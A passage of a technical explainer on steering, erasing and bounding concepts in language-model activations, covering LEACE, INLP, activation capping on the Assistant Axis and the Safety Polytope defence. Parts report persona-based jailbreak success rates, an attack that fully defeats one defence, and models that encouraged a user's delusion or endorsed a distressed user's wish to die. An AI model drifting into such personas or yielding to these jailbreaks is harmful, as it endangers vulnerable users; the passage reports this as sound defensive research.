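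Finally, a vector that passes these tests may still make the model worse at other tasks. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post by researchers who had found that steering often lowers performance substantially, criticises many papers for not measuring this damage or for measuring it in ways that understate it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks with the vector switched on and checking how much perplexity rises on high-quality text.

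## Removing a component or keeping it within bounds

Adding a steering vector changes every activation in the same way, including those that needed no change. A constraint changes an activation only as much as is needed to meet a condition. The simplest condition is that one component must be zero.

### Subtracting the projection

To remove politeness from the earlier activation h = (3, 1), subtract its projection on the politeness direction v = (0.6, 0.8):

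h′ = h − (h · v)v = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

Removing a component subtracts an activation's projection onto a direction, leaving only the part perpendicular to that direction. An activation with a projection of 5 would lose 5, and one with a projection of 0 would not change. Removing the component can also weaken a safeguard that depends on that direction.

Zero is not always a neutral value for a projection. Suppose the projections of ordinary sentences all lie between 4 and 8, with rude sentences near 4 and polite ones near 8. The model never produces a projection of zero for these sentences. Setting every projection to the average, 6, removes the same information with a smaller change.

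Removing a direction may not stop a new probe from detecting the concept. In the earlier example, the averages of the polite and rude groups differ by (1, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The best probe uses the direction (0.78, −0.62) and gets 80 per cent of sentences right. If you remove that direction, a newly trained probe still gets 59 per cent right, because part of the difference between the averages, (0.39, 0.49), is perpendicular to it. If you remove (1, 0) instead, the two groups become identical and the best new probe gets 50 per cent.

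### Repeating the removal

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) handled leftover information by repeating the removal. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label. The null space of a probe is the set of vectors whose dot product with the probe is zero.

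"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. It used the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" along the line between those two words, plus 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly, as expected, because their labels came from their positions along that line. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent.

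The choice of directions mattered as much as their number. Removing ten directions found by INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten picked by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7 per cent.

But INLP removes the directions that best predict a concept, which may not be the directions in which the groups differ. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, removing the direction between the group means, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

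*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds a similar contrast in language models when removing information about whether an answer is correct. It evaluates probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct example above a random incorrect one. In GPT-2, removing INLP's first direction lowered the AUC on the training examples only from 1.00 to 0.94. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUC was still between 0.72 and 0.75 in the three largest models tested (3 to 7 billion parameters). RLACE, a method that searches for the most damaging direction to remove, lowered the AUC to about 0.5 in all five models.

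### A guarantee against linear probes

*LEACE* (2023) shows that removal succeeds, meaning a linear probe can learn nothing about the concept, if and only if every group has the same average activation. The "if" part holds because a linear probe's average score over the polite sentences equals its score for the average polite activation, and likewise for the rude sentences. If the two average activations are the same, every linear probe therefore gives both groups the same average score. With any convex training loss, including the usual ones such as logistic regression's, the best probe then does no better than one that ignores the activation.

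Many edits make the averages equal. The method, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the one with the smallest average squared change. For two groups, let δ be the difference of means, μ the overall average, and w the best probe's vector, scaled so that w · δ = 1. The edit is

h′ = h − (w · (h − μ))δ

LEACE therefore measures the concept with the reading vector and subtracts it along the writing vector. In the politeness example, the reading vector is w = (1, −0.8) and the writing vector is δ = (1, 0). If the overall average is (0, 0), the activation (2, 1.5) has a reading of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and subtracting 0.8δ moves it to (1.2, 1.5).

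Plain removal of the first coordinate would move the point to (0, 1.5). LEACE can leave 1.2 in the first coordinate because that amount follows entirely from the second coordinate, which contains no information about politeness. The squared change, averaged over both groups, is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for plain removal.

*LEACE* tests the method on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

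A second test erased part of speech, such as noun or verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. The averages for the 18 parts of speech can differ in at most 17 independent directions, so LEACE needed to remove only 17. INLP removed 360 dimensions over twenty rounds, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by guessing. Erasure damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The earlier peak with INLP may have come from everything else it removed.

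### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only linear probes. After INLP, a linear classifier could no longer recover gender from the GloVe vectors, but a small neural network still did so with 85 per cent accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they might use any information that remains.

*LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every non-linear probe without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. Later methods have made progress without guaranteeing that every such probe will fail. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of biographies, then tested them with three further kinds of non-linear probe. These probes predicted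 gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common one, though another kind of probe might do better. Accuracy at predicting profession stayed between 73 and 75 per cent.

Even a linear score can sometimes separate groups with equal averages. Suppose that after erasure every rude sentence scores 0, while 90 per cent of polite sentences score 1 and the rest score −9. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of the sentences correctly if the groups are the same size. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers convex training losses, and accuracy isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC.

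The averages also only have to match over the whole data set. If women score higher than men among nurses and lower among surgeons, the differences can cancel overall, and a probe could still detect gender within each profession. In the BERT experiment, erasure cut the typical gap between how often the profession classifier recognised women and men from 20 percentage points to 8, but the gap rose to 16 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Gender differences remaining within professions may explain this rise.

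Finally, the same edit can affect probes and model behaviour differently. If you shrink the politeness component to a tenth of its size, a newly trained probe can multiply its weight by ten and read politeness as well as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) found that probe accuracy averaged 89.3 per cent both before and after applying a method that shrinks components without deleting them. But the model's later layers have fixed weights and can't compensate, so shrinking a component may change what the model writes even though a probe can still find the component.

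### A floor under one component

Sometimes the aim is to stop a component from falling too low. With a floor τ, the rule is

h′ = h + max(τ − h · v, 0)v

If the floor is 3.5, the running example's projection is 0.9 too low. Adding 0.9v moves the activation to (3.54, 1.72), which has a projection of 3.5. The activation (6, 2) has a projection of 5.2, so the rule doesn't change it. For a ceiling, the rule subtracts a multiple of v from any activation whose projection is too high.

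In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a floor to keep chat models in character. Developers train these models to answer as a helpful AI assistant, but the models can play many other characters. The team studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and began with a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost.

For each role, the researchers combined 5 instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, and discarded those that a judge model found out of character. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over each role's remaining replies. Some roles gave two vectors, one for replies fully in character and one for replies in which the model still called itself an AI.

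They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants. The models' ordinary replies lay very close to the evaluator and consultant end.

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, the average activation of ordinary replies minus the average for fully played roles. Its cosine with the direction of greatest variation was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models because the direction of greatest variation may represent something else in them. In Llama 3.1 70B, that direction did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

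Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but when steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to comply with persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to help with something harmful by giving it a character who would.

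### Drift over a conversation

Lu and colleagues also had other language models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The projection on the axis stayed in the assistant's range in conversations about coding and mostly stayed there in those about writing. It fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, for all three models and all three simulated users.

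The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Drift may therefore depend more on what users keep asking than on the length of the conversation. In one example, a jailbreak had made Qwen act as a dealer in inside information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions raised its projection on the axis again. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

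A low projection is a warning sign of harmful replies. The projection after one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn. However, a low projection doesn't show which character has replaced the assistant. The "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

In longer coding tests, however, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some frontier models. It examined agentic sessions, in which a model works through a task in many steps, including one session of 9,643 steps. It measured drift from the models' replies, whereas the axis is measured from activations, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

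### Setting the floor

To set the floor, Lu and colleagues collected the projections of 912,000 replies, some written as the ordinary assistant and others in character. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The team describes the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, so the percentiles seem to be numbered starting from the assistant's end.

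The chosen floor was close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so roughly half of ordinary activations may fall below it and have to be raised slightly. The rule probably acts much more often than the word "floor" suggests.

The team calls the method activation capping, although the limit here is a minimum. Capping one layer was not enough. The best settings capped activations at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each network.

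Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent cut would still leave a success rate of 26 to 35 per cent. The team reports capping results only for Qwen and Llama. It also chose the settings using the same tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

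Four benchmarks tested whether the intervention weakened instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics or emotional intelligence. The combined score did not fall, and some settings slightly raised individual scores.

The team also replayed several troubling conversations with the floor in place. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was a new kind of mind, and the original model's replies encouraged this belief while the user's family grew worried. The capped model's replies were more cautious. In another, Llama's original replies endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

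These are individual examples with simulated users, and neither model was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues also doubt that one direction captures everything about the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only for measurement.

### Many bounds at once

A single floor can't express several requirements. Suppose the running example must have a politeness projection of at least 3.5 and a second coordinate of at most 1.5. Raising the projection alone gives (3.54, 1.72), which violates the second requirement. The nearest point that satisfies both is (3.83, 1.5), the corner where the two boundaries meet. Each requirement has a flat boundary, and the region that satisfies all of them is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon.

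Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learned the faces from examples of safe and unsafe text. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), first passes the activation through an encoder, which is a linear layer followed by a ReLU. The encoder turns it into a list f of 16,384 features, and a penalty keeps most of them small or zero. Face k then imposes the rule

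φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where training sets both the direction φₖ and the limit ξₖ. The allowed region has flat faces in the encoder's feature space, but it can have bent boundaries in the original activation space.

A safe example must satisfy every rule by some margin, whereas an unsafe one needs to break only one. If the margin is 1, a safe example 0.4 inside a face adds 0.6 to the training loss, and an unsafe example 0.3 outside its assigned face adds 0.7.

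Assigning each unsafe example to the face it violates most might leave a few faces with all the examples. SaP therefore randomly reassigns some examples to other faces they violate, until the examples are spread more evenly. Many faces still remained inactive.

When a new activation falls outside the allowed region, the ideal correction is the smallest change that satisfies every rule, where size is the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. SaP approximates this with 100 steps of gradient descent on the activation at layer 20, balancing the size of the change against penalties for broken rules. It repeats the check for each token the model writes. Because the solution is approximate, the corrected activation may still lie slightly outside the region.

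Chen and colleagues tested three models against nine kinds of attack. They trained the faces on examples from the three cases where each model was most vulnerable, excluding Adaptive Attack, which they kept for testing. The table gives attack success rates, accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests conversation.

| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
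|---|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks, before | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
| All nine attacks, after | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Adaptive Attack, before | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive Attack, after | 2% | 14% | 100% |
| MMLU, before | 45.8% | 63.4% | 52.7% |
| MMLU, after | 45.7% | 63.3% | 52.7% |
| MT-Bench, before | 6.00 | 7.26 | 6.03 |
| MT-Bench, after | 6.59 | 8.33 | 5.49 |

On Qwen, SaP reduced the average success rate of eight attacks to 0.8 per cent but did nothing against the ninth, Adaptive Attack. The average across all nine is therefore a poor guide to how well SaP protects the model, since an attacker who finds the right method can still succeed.

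The team also trained an ordinary neural classifier with the same number of parameters and used it for steering. On Llama, the classifier detected unsafe text more accurately than the polytope (97 per cent against 91). But one of the strongest attacks succeeded 27 per cent of the time when the classifier guided the steering, compared with 0.4 per cent when the polytope did.

The encoder was essential in the two larger models. Seven attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.5 per cent of the time on average without it and 1.7 per cent with it. This suggests that a few dozen flat faces are not enough to separate safe from unsafe text in the original activation space, although the encoder also gives the method many more parameters to fit.

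### Side effects

Ordinary steering has many side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that, in three models, steering one behaviour measurably changed the other in 33 to 50 per cent of the tested pairs. Many of the changes reflected a trade-off between long, explanatory answers and short ones. Constraints should cause fewer side effects if they leave most activations unchanged, but the published tests use such different models and tasks that they can be compared only roughly.

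Removing a component changes every activation that contains it, even when the text is harmless. How much this harms performance depends on whether the model uses the concept and how much other information the method removes. *LEACE* separates these two effects by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B. It fits each layer's edit after applying the edits to earlier layers, because those edits change the later layers' inputs.

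Removing part-of-speech information raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no visible effect, so the model evidently relies on part of speech. An older method that equalised the same averages but ignored correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency. Much of the extra damage was therefore avoidable.

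A floor changes the component only when it falls below a set limit, and the Assistant Axis benchmarks showed no overall drop in performance. But those benchmarks don't test fiction or role-play, where a drop seems most likely. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, and the floor prevents this movement. It doesn't prevent all role-play, since Qwen was still willing to play the part in the insider-trading example with the floor applied.

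In another of the team's tests, Ministral answered "Sorry" wherever the polytope detected a violation. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the polytope must have flagged a great many harmless exam questions. MMLU scores had stayed the same when the polytope corrected the model instead, evidently because the corrections were mild enough to leave the answers intact.

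SaP's corrections were less mild during an attack, and Chen and colleagues report that they often made Ministral's replies incoherent. An incoherent reply counts as a successful defence because it gives the attacker nothing useful, so the low attack success rates don't measure how often the model gave a sensible refusal.

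## Concepts as regions

The safety polytope tests whether an activation lies inside an allowed region. Other researchers describe concepts in general as regions, but they use the word in two senses. One is a cluster of activations that share a meaning, such as those for country names. The other is a part of activation space where the network's later layers treat all activations alike. A cluster could straddle the border between two such parts, so evidence for one kind of region is not necessarily evidence for the other.

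### Convex concepts

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that human concepts are regions. In his theory of conceptual spaces, each domain, such as colour or taste, is a space with its own measure of distance. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) reports that he defines a natural property as a convex region of a domain. "Red" and "sweet" are properties because each belongs to a single domain, while a concept such as "apple" combines properties from several.

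A region is convex if every point between two members is also a member. If the region for red is convex and contains (2, 1) and (4, 3), it must also contain (3, 2). According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors justified convexity with experiments on how people divide up the space of colours, and with the fact that convex regions are easy to learn. Someone who has seen three examples of red can count the whole triangle between them as red. This inference could fail if the region were a ring, because the middle of a ring lies outside it. A convex region also has a centre, where the most typical members can lie, and *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) connects this to the psychological theory that people represent concepts by prototypes.

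Convexity would be useful for steering. If polite activations formed a convex region, any mixture of two of them would also be polite, and moving one towards the average polite activation would keep it polite. This guarantee would not apply to an activation that starts outside the region.

Whether a region is convex depends on how you measure distance, because a point is "between" two others if passing through it adds no distance to the trip. If you can only travel parallel to the axes, as on a grid of streets, then (1, 0) lies between (0, 0) and (1, 1), since the two legs of length 1 add up to the full distance of 2. Under this measure, the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A box can't represent a correlation, such as redder apples being sweeter. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces* therefore also defines star-shaped regions, which only have to include the points between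 each member and a central set.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, found approximately convex regions in models of images, audio, human activity, text and medical images. Fine-tuning generally made the regions for the labels more convex. This is less surprising in the last layer, because a typical classifier picks the label with the highest linear score. The points that get a given label therefore lie within flat boundaries and form a convex region. Training pushes examples into the regions for their correct labels.

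The team also found evidence that more convex regions before fine-tuning predict better performance afterwards. This result is more informative, although a network that already separates the labels well would probably have both more convex regions and better performance after fine-tuning.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINO, suggests why convex shapes might arise. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different positions, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If the vectors are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0) and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the output is (2, 1). The output stays inside the triangle with those three corners whatever the weights are. The paper treats concepts as convex regions of this kind, whose extreme points, called archetypes, serve as prototypes.

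In this picture, a concept reaches its maximum strength at the archetype, whereas a direction has no natural end. Attention makes convex concept regions plausible but does not guarantee them, because the argument covers only the output of one head on one input. The corners move when the input changes, and the residual stream also contains what the MLPs and earlier layers have added.

### How a ReLU network divides up space

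The second kind of region is easiest to see in a network built from ReLUs. Take an activation (x, y) and a small network with two neurons:

a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(x + y − 2)

output = a + 2b

A neuron is on if its output is above zero and off otherwise. The lines x = y and x + y = 2 mark where the neurons switch. They cut the plane into four pieces, and the output follows a different linear formula in each:

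| First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | x − y |
| Off | On | 2x + 2y − 4 |
| On | On | 3x + y − 4 |

The same thing happens with more neurons and layers. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) labels each piece with a code of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proved that the pieces are convex polytopes. For a fixed code, every neuron's input is a linear function of the network's input, so each "on" or "off" is a linear inequality, and a set of linear inequalities defines a convex region. N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ codes. Ten neurons could give 1,024, and the thousands in a single layer of a language model could give too many to list.

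This is a problem for any description of a network that uses only directions. In the example, adding (t, 0) to the point (0, 1) leaves both neurons off and the output at zero up to t = 1. Beyond that, both neurons are on and the output rises by 3 for each unit of t. The same direction therefore has no effect in one polytope and a strong effect in the next. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued on these grounds, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, that polytopes should replace directions as the basic units of description.

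This account fits language models only roughly. Many use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, and attention isn't piecewise linear, so their polytopes don't have sharp boundaries. The large number of polytopes is a bigger problem. If neighbouring polytopes have almost the same linear map, most of the boundaries between them make no practical difference.

### Stable regions in the residual stream

In 2024, researchers found much larger regions that do make a difference. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the model with the mixture

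A + α(B − A)

in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly changed again. The team concluded that A and B lay in two stable regions with a sharp border between them.

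They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, in Qwen2 and OLMo models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. In untrained networks, the output changed at a nearly steady rate. The path between two prompts seemed to cross only one border, but hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along it in the last layer alone, so a stable region must contain many polytopes.

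The claim that these regions correspond to meanings is less secure. When two prompts differed only in their last words, and those words were similar, such as "mist" and "dust", the output changed steadily, which the team took as a sign that both prompts lay in one region. But they plotted the change as a fraction of the total change, so the curves don't show whether the total was small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

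Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced the flat stretches in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. The plateaus remained when they held the outputs of all the attention blocks fixed along the path, but disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed. Each further layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. Neurons also switched on or off more often per unit of distance at the border than elsewhere on the path. The border of a stable region is therefore probably a place where the edges of many polytopes lie close together, which connects the two scales. The evidence comes from one older model and a few prompt pairs.

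### Are the borders related to concepts?

Superposition gives a reason to expect plateaus, because a network that ignored small readings would keep interference between concepts from building up. The network would still have to respond to real concepts, so the border of a plateau should be closer along a concept's direction than along a mixture of two concepts.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the network passed a threshold. They used pairs of directions, such as wealth and gender, and mixtures of each pair. They fitted an exponent p to the shape of the border formed by these angles. With p = 2, the border is an ellipse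 and neither direction is special. A larger p means that mixtures have to be rotated further to pass the threshold.

The median exponent p was 2.30 for difference-of-means directions and 2.19 for sparse autoencoder directions. It was 2.02 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired activations. The exponent also fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the concept directions towards random ones. This is good evidence that the models process concept directions differently from arbitrary ones.

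The difference is small, however. If two directions each reach the border at the same distance, an even mixture has to go further by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2.3, this is about 1.05, so the mixture needs a push only 5 per cent larger. In a toy network with known concepts, p was between 3 and 3.4, so the mixture needed a push 12 to 15 per cent larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's true ones, which would lower p. They also report that, in preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts.

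Janiak and colleagues had not seen stable regions in Gemma, which made it an exception, but the later study found plateaus in its main model, Gemma-2-9B.

Adding concept directions together doesn't seem to be enough to create a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder directions and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations.

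### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin, keeping its norm constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed with the angle. Real activations lay in basins, stretches of the circle where the output changed slowly. A barrier where the output changed quickly usually separated two real activations.

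For comparison, the team drew artificial activations from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Pairs of artificial activations usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.996 in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. So the barriers depend on more than the mean and covariance of the activations.

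On this account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another. It fails if the vector is too short to cross the barrier or so long that the activation lands beyond the basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from ordinary answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction. Moving the activation of only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless question.

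The team then tested whether aiming for a basin improves steering. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese, using the difference between its mean activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia text as the steering direction. For each activation, their adaptive method measures the basins along this direction and chooses the strength that moves the activation to the bottom of the next basin. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese, on 10,000 positions from each source.

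| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| The plain difference of means | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each activation, found by trial | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method needed no tuning and did better than the tuned strength on both sources. But on Wikipedia it closed only about 9 per cent of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible one, compared with 41 per cent on other web text. Basins evidently contain some information about how far to steer, but most of the variation in the best strength for Wikipedia text must have another explanation.

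### Mixtures of factor analysers

Finding a basin takes many runs through part of the network for each activation. Clusters are easier to map, because you only need to record activations and see where they fall. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s. It describes each activation x in region k as

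x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centroid. Wₖ has ten columns, each a vector in activation space, and z is a list of ten numbers giving the amount of each column to add. The noise is independent across dimensions. In a region about films, the centroid would represent films in general, and z might distinguish a spy thriller from a television comedy.

Using only ten columns keeps the model small. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, fully describing how a cluster spreads would take about 8.4 million numbers, while ten columns take about 41,000. You can rotate the columns among themselves without changing the cluster, so the individual columns have no fixed meaning and only the ten-dimensional subspace they span is well defined.

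To assign an activation to a region, the method compares how well each region explains it:

share of region k = πₖ pₖ(x) / (sum of πⱼ pⱼ(x) over all regions j)

The weight πₖ says how common the region is, and pₖ(x) is the probability density that the region gives to x. The shares add up to 1. The nearest centroid doesn't always win. Suppose two equally common regions have one column each and a noise variance of 1:

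- Region A has its centroid at (0, 0) and the column (3, 0).
- Region B has its centroid at (6, 0) and the column (0, 3).

The activation (4, 0) is 4 units from A's centroid and 2 from B's. But A's variance along the first axis is 3² + 1 = 10, while B's is only 1, so the activation is 1.3 standard deviations from A's centroid and 2 from B's, and A gets a share of 77 per cent. Within A, the method's best estimate of z is 1.2, which reconstructs the activation as (3.6, 0) and leaves 0.4 as noise.

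These regions need not be convex. For example, two regions on a line might both be centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The narrow region covers everything between about −1.7 and 1.7. The points −3 and 3 both belong to the broad region, but the point halfway between them belongs to the narrow one. A cluster of activations can therefore share a meaning without having the property Gärdenfors described, that any mixture of two members is also a member.

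### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these models, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. Each training run used 100 million activations from a large collection of text. The centroids started at the centres found by k-means, a simpler clustering method. Gradient descent then adjusted the centroids, columns, weights and noise together to make the activations as probable as possible.

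Some of the resulting regions covered a broad theme, such as films or emotions, while others covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts. The team tested what each part of a region contributes by intervening on it and seeing which tokens became more probable. For the "National" region, moving towards the centroid promoted words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". One column promoted sports words such as "League" and "Hockey", and another promoted "Commission" and "Congress".

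Most of Gemma's regions were narrow when there were many of them, while most of Llama's stayed broad even when there were 32,000. This may reflect a real difference between the models, with Gemma's activations being grouped by token and Llama's by subject.

The team also measured how much of each activation people could interpret. They broke 50 activations into parts with each method and calculated the share of the parts' total length that came from parts that made sense in context. This share was 96 per cent for the mixture models and 29 per cent for sparse autoencoders. The comparison isn't quite even, because a mixture model has only two parts to judge, the centroid and the position within the region, while a sparse autoencoder has many, and the team judged the two methods by different procedures. A theme as general as "films" is also easy to recognise in a text about films.

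### Moving to a centroid or within a region

The two parts of the model suggest two ways to steer. The first moves the activation some of the way to a centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ, with α between 0 and 1

The second shifts it by a combination of the region's columns, with v giving the amount of each:

x′ = x + Wv

The formulas differ because a centroid is a place and a column is a displacement. If the activation is (3, 1) and the centroid is (5, 5), they are 4.47 apart. The table compares moving towards the centroid with simply adding a multiple of the centroid's vector:

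| α | Moving towards μ | Distance from μ | Adding αμ | Distance from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (4, 3) | 2.24 | (5.5, 3.5) | 1.58 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 0 | (8, 6) | 3.16 |
| 2 | Not allowed | – | (13, 11) | 10 |

Moving towards the centroid can't overshoot, because the remaining distance is always 1 − α times the original distance. Addition moves the activation closer to the centroid at first but then past it, and at α = 2 the activation is more than twice as far away as when it started.

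A fixed difference vector can also overshoot. Adding (2, 4) to the activation (3, 1) moves it exactly to the centroid, (5, 5). But the activation (5, 4) is only 1 unit from the centroid, and adding the same vector moves it to (7, 8), which is 3.6 units away. Moving towards the centroid instead adds α(μ − x), so the change is smaller for activations that are already close.

However, the first formula also multiplies the difference between any two activations by 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the activations of two sentences at that layer differ by half as much as before, and at α = 1 every activation becomes the same point. The path is also a straight line, so it can cross regions where the model's activations never fall, as White's straight lines did in image generators. Shafran and colleagues tried values of α from 0.15 to 0.8.

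On 100 regions in Gemma-2-2B, moving towards the centroid scored 0.24 on average and adding the centroid scored 0.12, on a scale that runs to 2. For sparse autoencoder directions, addition scored slightly higher, at 0.195 compared with 0.177. This fits the idea that centroids are places and autoencoder directions are displacements. Adding a whole centroid is a weak baseline, though, because it also adds what all activations have in common. Subtracting the overall average from the centroid first would have been a fairer test.

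### Results on localisation and steering

Localisation tests whether a method can pick out the part of an activation that carries one piece of information, such as the continent a city is in. If it has, replacing that part with the one from another city should change the model's answer to the other city's continent. Shafran and colleagues used an existing benchmark with three such tasks and a fourth about multiple-choice questions, where the model must track the position of the correct option. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS is the strongest supervised method on the benchmark, and the other two methods use labels only to choose among parts they have already found.

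| Task | Gemma: autoencoder | Gemma: MFA | Gemma: DAS | Llama: autoencoder | Llama: MFA | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture models beat the sparse autoencoders in all eight comparisons. But the team trained new mixture models on the benchmark's own training data, with 25 to 250 regions, and reported results from the best settings. The autoencoders were large public ones trained on general text. That difference probably accounts for some of the advantage.

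A further check weakens the first three tasks as evidence for regions. A single factor analyser, which has just one region, scored the same as the mixture on those tasks. On multiple choice, however, its accuracy was only about 35 per cent in both models. Using centroids without the columns also lowered Gemma's multiple-choice score from 80 to 39 per cent. The support for the full model, with several regions and variation inside each, therefore comes from the multiple-choice task.

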